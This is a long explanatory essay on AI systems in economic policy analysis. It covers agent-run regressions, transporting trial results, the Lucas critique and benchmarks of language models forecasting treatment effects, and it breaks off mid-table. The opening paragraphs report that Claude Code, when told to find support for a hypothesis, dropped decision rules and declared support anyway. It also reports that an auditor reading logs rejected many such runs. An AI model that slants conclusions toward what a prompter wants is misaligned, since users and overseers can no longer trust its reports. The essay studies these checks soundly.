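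When Claude Code followed the instruction to find support, its estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the range of chance. The agent did change how it drew conclusions from the estimates, which a reader who checked only the regressions would have missed. Twelve of the 20 plans now contained no rule for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis, and the agent declared support in at least ten of those 12 runs. Under the neutral prompt, nine plans had no such rule, and the agent declared support in only two of those runs.

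Alizadeh and colleagues also asked whether agents narrow the range of analyses, a common worry when many researchers use the same few systems. Claude Code ran 1,058 models in its 20 neutral runs, compared with 359 for Codex and 342 for 20 of the human teams. They concluded that Codex matched human diversity and Claude Code exceeded it. But two typical Codex models shared about 70% of their choices, compared with about 45% for two from human teams or two from Claude Code. Both agents also varied the countries less than the human teams did. Only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams. Twenty runs may therefore agree partly because they all left out the same countries, and using more than one AI system is worthwhile.

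### Checks to ask for

Someone who commissions an analysis from an AI system can test how much the result depends on the analyst by having the system write its plan before it sees any results. The plan should name the outcome, the sample and the main specification, and state a rule for the conclusion, such as "the rent cap lowers rents if the 95% range for its effect is entirely below zero". It is a warning sign if the plan has no such rule or the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

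The user should then ask for every specification the system ran, taken from the saved code and logs instead of the system's own summary. If the system tried 100 and the main result is among the three most favourable, the user needs to know why it chose that one. Logs can also reveal faults that are hidden in a polished report. In a study by Bertran and colleagues, an auditor that read the full records rejected 57% of the runs in which the system was most strongly encouraged to search for support, compared with 23% of the neutral runs.

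The last two checks repeat the analysis with opposing beliefs in the prompt, and repeat all of it on scrambled data without telling the agents. For a study of rent caps, scrambling means shuffling which cities had a cap and leaving everything else unchanged. The shuffling has to be by city rather than by tenant because a cap applies to a whole city. Several shuffles are better than one, since a single shuffle can match the rents by chance. The table gives invented figures for a cap's estimated effect on monthly rent, each an average of 20 runs.

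| Belief in the prompt | Real data | Scrambled data |
|---|---|---|
| Caps lower rents | −$70 | −$15 |
| None | −$50 | $0 |
| Caps raise rents | −$30 | +$15 |

At the price Miao and colleagues paid, these 120 runs would cost about $200. Opposing beliefs move the estimate from −$70 to −$30 on the real data, but they also move it by $30 on scrambled data, where there is no effect to find. An adviser should therefore give little weight to the difference between −$70 and −$30. But all three groups find lower rents in the real data, and the neutral estimate falls to zero when the data are scrambled, so the agents did not invent the −$50.

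The agents may still be wrong to credit the cap with the −$50. Scrambling breaks the link between caps and confounders as well as the link between caps and rents. If councils tend to pass caps just as a hiring boom is ending, rents in those cities will fall behind rents elsewhere with or without a cap. Agents that do not adjust for the boom will find the −$50 in the real data and no effect in the scrambled data, whatever the prompt told them to believe.

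## Carrying a result to another place, time or scale

Suppose a rent cap did lower rents by $50 in the cities in the data. A council in another country still can't assume that a cap would lower its own rents by the same amount, because its tenants, landlords and building laws are different. *Transport* means applying an effect measured in one place, time or scale to another. It requires further assumptions, even when the original estimate comes from a perfect randomized trial.

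### Reweighting a trial's results

Suppose a trial finds that school grants raise enrolment by 10 percentage points in cities and 2 points in villages. In the country that ran the trial, 80% of children live in cities, so the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. In a country where 20% do, the average effect would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. An adviser who quotes 8.4 points to the second government gives it a figure more than twice the likely benefit.

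Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general formula:

P\*(Y | do(X)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | do(X), z) P\*(z).

The asterisk marks the new place, and z is a group, such as city children. The formula looks like the one for adjusting for a confounder, but the results within each group come from the trial and the weights come from the new place. To get the 3.6, an analyst applies the formula once with the grants and once without, then subtracts.

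The formula holds if members of the same group would respond the same way in both places, and if the policy does not move people between groups. Whether they would respond the same way depends on why the two places differ. Suppose the grants raise enrolment by 10 percentage points among children with a secondary school nearby and have no effect on the rest. In the trial, every city child had a school nearby, but only one in five village children did.

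| Why only 20% of children in the new country live in "cities" | Formula | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| More of them live in villages like those in the trial | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Its census counts only very large towns as cities, and the countries are otherwise alike | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| More of them live in villages, but every village has a secondary school | 3.6 | 10 |

A learner that has only the trial and the census figure gets the same input in all three cases, as it did in worlds A and B. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transport requires causal knowledge about how the two populations came to differ. They suggest drawing a diagram of the causes and marking each variable whose mechanism might differ between the places. Leaving the outcome unmarked means assuming that similar people respond alike. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl,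 2013) gives a complete procedure for determining from such a diagram whether any formula can carry the result across. An AI system can run the procedure immediately, but it needs evidence to decide which variables to mark.

### How much effects vary

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) measured how well results generalise from one programme to another, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, from bed nets to microfinance. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, summarises the findings. One study's result correctly predicts the sign of a similar study's effect 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The predicted size is typically off by about 249%, or about 10 points for an effect of 4 points.

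The 61% is a median, and programmes differ widely. In an earlier presentation of the research, Vivalt (2019) reported that the sign of the effect was predictable at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria and for conditional cash transfers on school enrolment. For microfinance and financial literacy training, the figure was barely above 50% for most outcomes. Sampling error accounted for only about 9% of the variation, so larger trials would not have made the results agree.

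Vivalt's model treats the true effect in each place as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If μ is 0.10 SD and τ is 0.15 SD, the policy has a 75% chance of helping in the next place. A thousand more studies would let us estimate μ almost exactly, but the chance would stay at 75% unless somebody found out why the effect differs between places.

To explain why results differ between studies, Vivalt picked the study characteristic that fitted best for each programme and outcome. This reduced the unexplained variance by about two thirds for the effect of deworming on children's weight, but only by about a fifth for the effect of cash transfers on enrolment. The deworming figure rests on only nine studies, so a characteristic can fit well by chance, as irrelevant factors did in research on why countries grew.

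### A rigorous study from far away or a weaker one nearby

Governments often have to choose between a randomized trial from another country and a non-randomized study from their own. In *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, Pritchett and Sandefur (2015) compared the two for microcredit, migration and education. On average, the local studies gave estimates closer to the true effect, even though confounders may have biased them.

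They judged closeness by mean squared error, which adds the square of each source of error. The table applies it to invented figures, in percentage points, where the true effects in any two places typically differ by 4 points.

| Evidence | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local study with a bias of 3 and a standard error of 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 3.2 |
| One trial from elsewhere with a standard error of 1 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 4.1 |
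| Average of very many trials from elsewhere | 8 | 2.8 |
| Local study and average combined | 4.4 | 2.1 |

The average of many trials has the smallest squared error (8), followed by the local study (10) and the single trial (16). The single trial's error is twice that of the average because two places each vary around the average. If the errors in the local study and the average are unrelated, an adviser can get a better estimate by combining them, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error. If the local study finds 7 points and the average is 3, the combined estimate is (7/10 + 3/8) / (1/10 + 1/8) = 4.8 points.

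A language model may know a famous foreign trial well and an obscure local report badly or not at all, so it could rely too heavily on the foreign trial. A World Bank blog post doubted that anyone makes policy from one distant experiment while ignoring local evidence, but a model with these gaps could make that mistake.

*Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) also explains why reweighting often fails. In important cases, effects vary because of a country's institutions or its whole economy, not the characteristics of the people in the trial. Everyone in a local trial lives under the same institutions, so the trial can't show how those institutions change the effect.

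### The same contract under two employers

A Kenyan trial showed the effect of one such institution by varying it. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied teachers on fixed-term contracts, whom schools could in principle let go for poor work. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that such teachers raised test scores. Bold and colleagues randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. The charity World Vision managed an extra contract teacher at each school in the first group, the government did so under identical terms in the second, and schools in the third got no extra teacher.

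| Adjustment for earlier test scores | Charity | Government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 (0.109) | 0.124 (0.106) | 0.029 (0.119) |
| School's average score before the trial | 0.184 (0.088) | 0.021 (0.090) | 0.163 (0.095) |
| Each school compared with itself | 0.175 (0.091) | −0.022 (0.095) | 0.197 (0.094) |

The effects are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted estimates, in which the charity's teachers helped and the government's made no difference. The schools in the government group started with higher scores, and the unadjusted estimates include that head start in the programme's effect. Adjusting for it is reasonable because the researchers assigned schools by drawing coloured balls from bags, so the imbalance was probably luck. But the gap between the charity's and the government's effects depends on the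 adjustment, and even then it is only about twice its standard error, so the finding is less certain than its fame suggests.

The likely reasons for the gap were political and administrative. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, which made the threat of losing a contract less believable. Bold and colleagues found what they call tentative evidence that this weakened performance only among government-managed teachers. These teachers also waited longer for their pay, and scores improved less where the delays were longer.

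Reweighting the results of a trial that a charity ran alone by age, income or region could not have predicted this. Bold and colleagues accept that governments can expand successful programmes, and cite mass deworming as an example. But in Vivalt's larger sample, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after adjusting for sample size.

When a policy seems to work less well at scale, part of the drop may come from an original estimate that was too high. *Generalisability* reports DellaVigna and Linos's comparison of two sets of trials of "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter. On average, nudges in trials published in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, while those in 126 trials by two American nudge units raised it by 1.4. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap.

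### When everyone gets the programme

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* warns that a local experiment measures a partial effect, and that other people's reactions can undo this effect once the policy spreads. Wages and prices are the clearest case. In a hypothetical city, skilled jobs pay $30,000 and unskilled jobs pay $25,000, and a course turns unskilled workers into skilled ones.

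| | 500 people trained | Half of the unskilled trained |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled wage | $30,000 | $28,000 |
| Unskilled wage | $25,000 | $26,000 |
| Difference between trained and untrained | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Gain to each trained worker, compared with no course | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Change for those already skilled | $0 | −$2,000 |

Suppose a trial of a training programme with 500 places correctly finds that training raises a worker's pay by $5,000. At full scale the gain is only $3,000, and part of it comes at the expense of workers who were already skilled, whose wages fall. Repeating the trial inside the expanded programme would give an estimate of $2,000, which is too low because the expansion has also raised the pay of the untrained comparison group.

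Researchers can capture some of these effects by assigning whole towns, rather than individuals, to the programme. The difference between towns with and without the programme then includes changes in local wages, but not changes in national prices or taxes. Estimating those requires an economic model, however much data small trials provide.

### How a stable relation disappears

Results can also fail to carry over from one period to another in the same country. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. If policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

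Its standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that when prices rise faster than people expected, labour turns out cheap for firms, and they hire more:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation).

For decades inflation has moved unpredictably between 1% and 3%, and everyone has expected 2%. Unemployment has therefore been 6% in years with 1% inflation and 4% in years with 3%. An analyst finds that the record exactly fits the line unemployment = 7 − inflation, so the government aims for 5% inflation to bring unemployment down to 2%.

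| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment on the old line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Year 1 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Year 2 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Year 3, back to 2% inflation | 5% | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The policy works for a year because 5% inflation takes people by surprise. Then workers and firms build that rate into their contracts, and unemployment returns to 5% with higher inflation than before. Keeping unemployment at 2% would take 8% inflation in the second year and 11% in the third. Bringing inflation back down causes a recession.

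The analyst could not have foreseen the problem from the old data. Expected inflation never changed in that period, so the data fit equally well whether unemployment depends on inflation itself or only on unexpected inflation. More decades of data under the same policy would not help, but data from a country where inflation had changed might.

How often the Lucas critique matters in practice is an empirical question. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues recount that Keynesian economists rejected it as a general principle and argued that the parameters of their models had stayed stable through the 1970s. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument by Leeper and Zha that past responses remain a fair guide to the effects of modest policy changes, because the public would take a long time to notice them.

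The effects of persistent policy changes are harder to predict, even with good data. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, found that existing studies of interest rates mostly cover short-lived changes. That evidence was nearly enough to estimate how the Great Recession would have gone if interest rates could have fallen well below zero, but not enough for the inflation of 2021, where the options included promises about rates far ahead. Such promises could have lowered inflation with little or no short-run loss of output in standard models, but would have failed in models where firms give little weight to the distant future. Both kinds of model match the evidence on short-lived changes.

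### Transformers in simulated economies

Neural networks can learn far more complicated relations than the equations Lucas criticised. In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas tested whether this gets around his critique. They simulated data from a textbook model of the economy under many settings, trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) on the data, and tested it on settings it had not seen. Its forecasts were very close. When predicting the effect of a policy shock, it usually got the immediate direction right and the size roughly right, but the predicted effect then swung back and forth too much, sometimes with the wrong sign.

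The blog post *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* argued that the test was too easy. Gupta and Imas had given the network the model's parameters and shocks, which economists can't observe in the real world, and had drawn the test settings from the same range as the training settings. When another researcher moved the test settings outside that range, the results got worse. Gupta and Imas then added a version that received only economic outcomes, and it beat a standard statistical filter. They agree that the critique still applies.

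In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) ran a closer test by training networks under one policy rule and testing them under another. The table shows a transformer's errors, scaled by the usual spread of the variables. Under the rule used in training, the networks' errors were below 0.1.

| New policy in the simulated economy | Trained only under the old rule | Trained on simulated alternatives |
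|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| A central bank that reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The large errors occurred when the new policy moved the economy outside its old range. The stricter central bank kept the economy within that range, and the error stayed small. Much of the problem in these tests therefore looks like ordinary extrapolation.

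Xu's simulated alternatives covered the very policies in the test and came from the same model that supplied the right answers, so the last column does not show that the networks overcame the critique. Nobody has such a model of the real economy, and Xu warns that simulated data from a wrong model can be confidently wrong. Siddhartha Chib and Fei Tan (2025) trained a transformer on a mixture of simulated and real American data. According to the blog post that shares their paper's title, it predicted periods of near-zero interest rates well but forecast extreme deflation just before the inflation surge of 2021.

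These networks were trained only on numbers. A large language model is also trained on text about the 1970s, so it can warn a government that people will adjust. To estimate how fast they would adjust, it needs evidence from a comparable change.

### Mechanisms or averages

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a trial shows a policy worked where it was tested, and that a government elsewhere needs reasons to think it will work there too. Those reasons concern the mechanism and its *support factors*, the other conditions the policy needs to work. For example, school grants need a school within reach, and renewable contracts need an employer who will actually end them. Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, similarly argues that policy decisions should rest on an understanding that covers all the available evidence.

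The case for simple averaging is that people are good at inventing mechanisms after the fact. In a comment on the forum post *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, Vivalt welcomed better models of why results vary, but worried that people often reason from one specific study instead. An average at least uses every study, and nobody can adjust it to favour the one they prefer.

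But an average effect can be wrong for every setting it covers. If grants add 8 points where schools are near and nothing where they are far, and half of the trials took place in each setting, the average of 4 is wrong for both. The average is even more misleading when an effect changes sign between settings. Language models also scored much lower on such cases in a benchmark called EconCausal.

The sensible default is to start from the average effect across trials and adjust it only for support factors that have predicted results elsewhere. An AI system can test such factors with little effort. It names them before seeing any results, uses them to predict each trial's result from the other trials, and compares its errors with those from using the plain average. If its predictions are no more accurate than the average, it should use the average, with a wider range of uncertainty because the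 result is being applied in a new setting.

### Policies without a close precedent

For some policies, there are no similar cases to average, and no one has observed the mechanism under the relevant conditions. No country has paid every resident a permanent income large enough to live on. Trials can show how a few thousand people respond to several years of extra money, but not what happens to wages and rents when everyone receives it, how people plan around a payment they expect for life, or how the taxes needed to fund it change the result.

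An adviser can still carry over the parts of a result that evidence supports and say which parts are guesses. A government could also learn more by first paying whole towns and guaranteeing the money for decades, although it would have to wait for the answer.

No member has left the euro, and a government could not try leaving in one region first, because depositors across the country would start moving their money as soon as they heard of the plan.

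## Testing what a language model knows about policy effects

A language model can predict how leaving the euro would affect a country's income using only what it learned in training. Nobody can check that prediction, but researchers can grade a model's answers to questions that a trial has since settled. The results so far range from forecasts that clearly beat a simple guess to simulations that do no better than assuming a policy has no effect.

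### What a fair test needs

To make sure the answer is not available to the model, researchers should use results that became public after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends, and should turn off its web access.

The test also needs a benchmark to compare the model against. Many trials find small effects, so a forecast of zero will seldom be far off. If effects are typically 2 percentage points from zero, a model that typically misses by 2 points may sound accurate but is no better than forecasting zero every time.

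Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, instead measure how much real data a model's knowledge can replace. In an American household survey, a standard machine-learning method needed only about 20 people's records to predict hourly wages as well as a language model did, but about 600 to match it on home ownership. A city that can survey 50 workers would therefore do better to run the survey than to ask the model about wages. These tests covered predictions of outcomes, but Gao and colleagues also explain how to apply the measure to policy effects.

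### Remembering instead of forecasting

Models can recall a great deal of economic history. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly American statistics without giving it web access. The 2024 model had a training cutoff in April of that year. The table gives its typical errors in percentage points.

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth |
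|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 |

The model reproduced recent unemployment figures almost exactly. Its GDP figures followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. Its greater accuracy for later years may be partly due to a calmer economy, whose figures are easier to approximate.

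The errors also showed that the model mixed information that became available at different times. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and revise it later. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figures, the answers behaved like a blend of about 59% revised figures and 41% first estimates. When they asked for first estimates, the answers still behaved as if about a third of the blend were revised figures.

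Crane and colleagues then told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question, but its answers still leaned toward what happened next. For the years since 1990, the model's figure for growth in the current quarter was about 0.16 points higher when growth in the next quarter beat professional forecasts by 1 point. The link appears only after adjusting for current and past growth, and they call the evidence preliminary. Still, it is a reason to distrust another of their results. When they asked the model to play a forecaster at past dates, it was about as accurate as the professionals, and often slightly more so.

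Telling a model to forget is therefore an unreliable way to test it. A model asked to forecast the effect of San Francisco's 1994 rent control measure may be repeating a study in its training data. The test would be even less informative for newer models that have memorized more.

Some researchers test whether a model is recalling outcomes by comparing its accuracy before and after its training cutoff, but the comparison can be hard to interpret. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), every model was worse at forecasting whether cancer trials would be completed when the outcome came after GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. The models may have been unable to recall those outcomes, or the later trials may have been harder to forecast. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found no drop in accuracy in a test on drug research with models including Llama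 3.1, released in 2024. Approximate cutoff dates could have hidden a drop, as could trials that companies announced before the cutoff but started after it.

### Forecasting trials before their results appear

The best test so far uses *pre-registration*, the practice of filing a public description of a study before its results are known. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, looked for pre-registered studies whose results first appeared in 2026, and 39 of 100 candidates qualified. AI models turned the descriptions into 14,103 questions without seeing the results. One was how much a set of price offers would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. Most questions had no matching number in the final paper, and 1,459 from 36 papers passed all the checks.

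The models answered without web access. Vivalt dropped any paper with a finding that had come out early, even in a seminar abstract, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. The models flagged none of the 39 remaining papers but did flag some of the excluded ones, so the question can detect at least some recall.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of April 30, 2026, so its test used only the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported result. For a yes-or-no outcome that applies to half of all people, one SD is 50 percentage points, so 0.053 SD is about 2.7 points.

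The main score is the mean squared error. Every forecaster in the table faced the same questions, and every paper counts equally.

| Forecaster | Training cutoff | Mean squared error | Same, without the trials' sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
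| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | – | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than from always forecasting zero and 39% lower than from forecasting the other papers' average. The newer models all scored about the same, and better than GPT-5.1.

The last column allows for luck in the trials themselves. If a trial has a standard error of 0.1 SD, even a forecaster who knows the true effect will have an expected squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. Vivalt therefore averages

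(forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error)²,

using the 538 questions for which a standard error was available. On those questions, Astra's score falls from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so nearly two fifths of its apparent error was noise in the results.

The models also gave ranges meant to contain the actual result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges did so between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. GPT-5.1's ranges contained the result only 65.3% of the time, so they were too narrow. The models' errors were generally larger where their ranges were wider, so the ranges also indicated which cases were harder to predict. A forecaster who gave the same wide range every time could reach 80% without providing that information.

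These results are strong evidence that language models can predict policy effects to some degree without having memorized them. Removing the best-forecast papers, in case a model had been trained on them, did not put any model behind the benchmark. Plans that contained pilot results could also have helped the models. Three of Astra's 21 papers had such plans and supplied 611 of its 862 questions. Without those three papers, Astra's error is 0.023, still well below the 0.038 for the average of the other papers.

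But that average is an easy benchmark. It predicts the effect of a tutoring programme from studies of nursing homes, tax appeals and electricity use, whereas a careful adviser would start from earlier trials of tutoring. Vivalt approximated this with the collection of development studies from 2020, predicting each study from others on the same programme and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, or 0.035 after rescaling to account for the larger effects in those studies. The difference between 0.035 and Astra's 0.021 could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The test also includes no human forecasts of the same results. The models therefore beat guesses that ignore what the programme is, but we can't yet tell whether they beat a good review of the relevant trials.

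### What the trials leave out

Of the 39 candidate papers, 37 used randomization. The other two studied school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food assistance. Both used difference-in-differences, so grading a forecast of their results requires assuming parallel trends. No paper covers anything like a currency union or an industrial strategy.

The good coverage therefore may not hold for national policies. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve and are twice as large for national policies as for trials, but the model keeps its ranges the same width. Its 80% ranges would contain only 48% of the true effects. Nobody would notice the lower coverage, because no trial would measure the true effects.

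Vivalt also gave the models far more information than most users would. A pre-analysis plan specifies the policy, the participants, the outcome and the date of measurement. The models tended to do better when the description was longer, though other differences between the studies may explain that pattern. Still, someone who types one line about rent control should not expect the accuracy in the table.

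### Asking a model to play the participants

Researchers can ask a model to answer as each participant would, with and without the policy, and compare the averages, instead of asking it for the effect directly. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) did this with GPT-4, a 2023 model, for 70 American survey experiments. The correlation between its 476 predicted effects and the real ones was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts on one large experiment about emotions and gender. The correlation for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, was only 0.07.

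A high correlation means that a model ranks effects well, but the sizes it predicts can still be badly wrong. Suppose three policies have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the squared errors add up to 56, four times the 14 that result from predicting zero for all three. A government could use this model to choose among the three policies, but not to judge whether any of them is worth its cost.

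Hewitt and colleagues report in the final version of their study, published in 2026, that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects. Its predictions also correlated less strongly with the results of 15 *megastudies*, large experiments that test many interventions at once, though about as strongly as expert forecasters' predictions did.

Simulated answers can look realistic and still give the wrong effect. Suppose average support for a climate policy is 57 out of 100 without a message and 60 with it.

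| | Without the message | With it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 57 | 60 | +3 |
| Simulation 1 | 67 | 70 | +3 |
| Simulation 2 | 59 | 58 | −1 |

Simulation 2 is much closer to the real answers in both groups, but only simulation 1 gets the effect right, because its errors cancel.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, looked for this problem in a real experiment that tested 11 climate messages on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, from 2025. The models' predictions of individuals' answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as those of two simple regressions fitted to human answers. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

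Making simulated answers more realistic often made the estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of similar people's answers, errors in predicting individual answers shrank, but errors in estimating effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. Claude's error in estimating the effect on environmental action rose from 8 to 44 points. One likely reason is that the simulated participants' actions followed their beliefs too closely. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini.

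All three models were small and cheap even when new, so these results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Still, even if a current model simulated tenants realistically, that would not prove it knows how a rent cap affects them.

### Two vaccination trials

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They used GPT-4o (2024) and four open models: two versions of OLMo 2 (2024 and 2025) and two of Qwen3 (2025). Without data from the trials themselves, the models' estimates of vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants set aside for testing. After training on related trials and surveys, the four open models gave estimates of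 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for this effect.

Batistoni and colleagues then trained the open models on a pilot sample made up of a fifth of each trial. The models' predictions of vaccination rates became much more accurate. The table shows the results for their predictions of the effects.

| Typical error in the estimated effects (percentage points) | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained only on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
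| The pilot's own estimates, without a model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Forecasting no effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that sampling noise alone can produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

The models did no better than forecasting zero effect in Sweden, and not reliably better in Ghana. But sampling noise is so large here that even a forecast based on perfect knowledge of the true effects might not have clearly beaten a forecast of zero. A single trial of this size therefore cannot show whether a model, even a more capable one, understands the policy. Vivalt could detect skill because the test combined many trials.

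One close match may have come from memory. GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which is the published figure for the whole trial. The effect among the participants used for testing was 4.7 points. However, OLMo 2 did not reproduce the trial's results even though its training data include the trial, so having a trial in the training data does not guarantee recall.

These models did much worse than those in Vivalt's test, perhaps because they are older, or because they simulated individuals instead of forecasting the effect directly. Nobody has yet run the same models both ways on the same new trials.

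### A placebo test for forecasts

A user can check whether a model's forecast depends on the policy by replacing the policy with an irrelevant one. If the model predicts that a rent cap will lower rents by $50, and predicts nearly the same fall from a redesign of the city's library cards, the $50 forecast is not evidence about the effect of rent caps.

*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) applied this placebo test to medical trials, using models that included Llama 3.1 70B (2024) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025). Replacing the real treatment with an unrelated drug, such as an allergy medicine in heart trials, made the predicted effects smaller, as it should. These two models showed barely detectable skill, and larger models showed more.

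Li and Ji also rewrote three of the climate messages to argue the opposite. GPT-4o-mini's predictions for beliefs and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but its predictions for action showed no consistent pattern. A model can therefore predict how people's stated views will shift without reliably predicting how their behavior will change. A government that wants to know whether people will move house or take a job should test the model on that outcome.

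### When the effect changes sign

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know the direction of an effect, using 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers that later appeared in leading economics and finance journals. A model reads a description of the setting, the policy and the outcome, and decides whether the study found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or mixed results. Of 19 models, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) did best, and were right about 84% of the time.

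A harder version, with 415 pairs of studies, tests whether models can apply a result from one setting to another. For example, a model might get the result of an experiment with insurance subsidies in Jiangxi, China, and have to predict what larger subsidies did on an insurance exchange in Massachusetts. In 124 pairs, the two studies reported different results. The table gives average accuracy across the 19 models.

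| What the model saw besides the new setting | Both studies agree (291 pairs) | They differ (124 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| A study on an unrelated subject | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| The related study | 87.7% | 44.3% |

Copying the related study's answer every time would be right in 291 of 415 cases, or 70%. The models did only slightly better, averaging 75%. Seeing the related study made them more accurate when its result held in the new case and less accurate when it did not, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Quoting a famous foreign trial in a question may therefore pull the model's answer toward that trial's result. Asking first without the trial and then with it would show how much the answer depends on it.

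This weakness varies greatly between systems. When the two studies differed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) 66% and Qwen3 8B (2025) 14%. But the papers date from 1991 to 2025, so a model may have read the study it was supposed to predict. Lee and colleagues found no consistent fall in accuracy on papers released after the models' cutoffs, which suggests that such exposure doesn't explain the models' accuracy on average, though it could still explain the best model's.

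Three economists tried ten questions of each type. When the studies differed, the economists were right 47% of the time, compared with 36% for the commercial models on the same questions. When the researchers reversed or otherwise falsified the related study's result, the economists scored 23% and the models 50%. The sample is too small to rank people against AI, but the results show that the task is hard for specialists too.

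The models were worst at recognising findings of no effect, getting 19% of these right, compared with 78% of the increases and 64% of the decreases. A model that predicts effects where researchers found none would overstate what policies do, and it could easily learn to do this from journals that favour significant results.

The score exaggerates the problem, though, because "no significant effect" can also mean that a study was too small to detect one. Suppose a policy raises an outcome by 0.10 SD and a study's standard error is 0.08. Such a study will find no significant effect about three times in four, and the benchmark will then mark a model wrong for correctly predicting an increase.

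### Disputed findings scored as facts

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models in May 2026 on 40 well-known findings. One was that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made more of them late. Each model gave 2,000 answers across five kinds of prompt. For 26 of the findings, it had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change.

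| Model | Released | All 40 cases | The 26 three-way cases |
|---|---|---|---|
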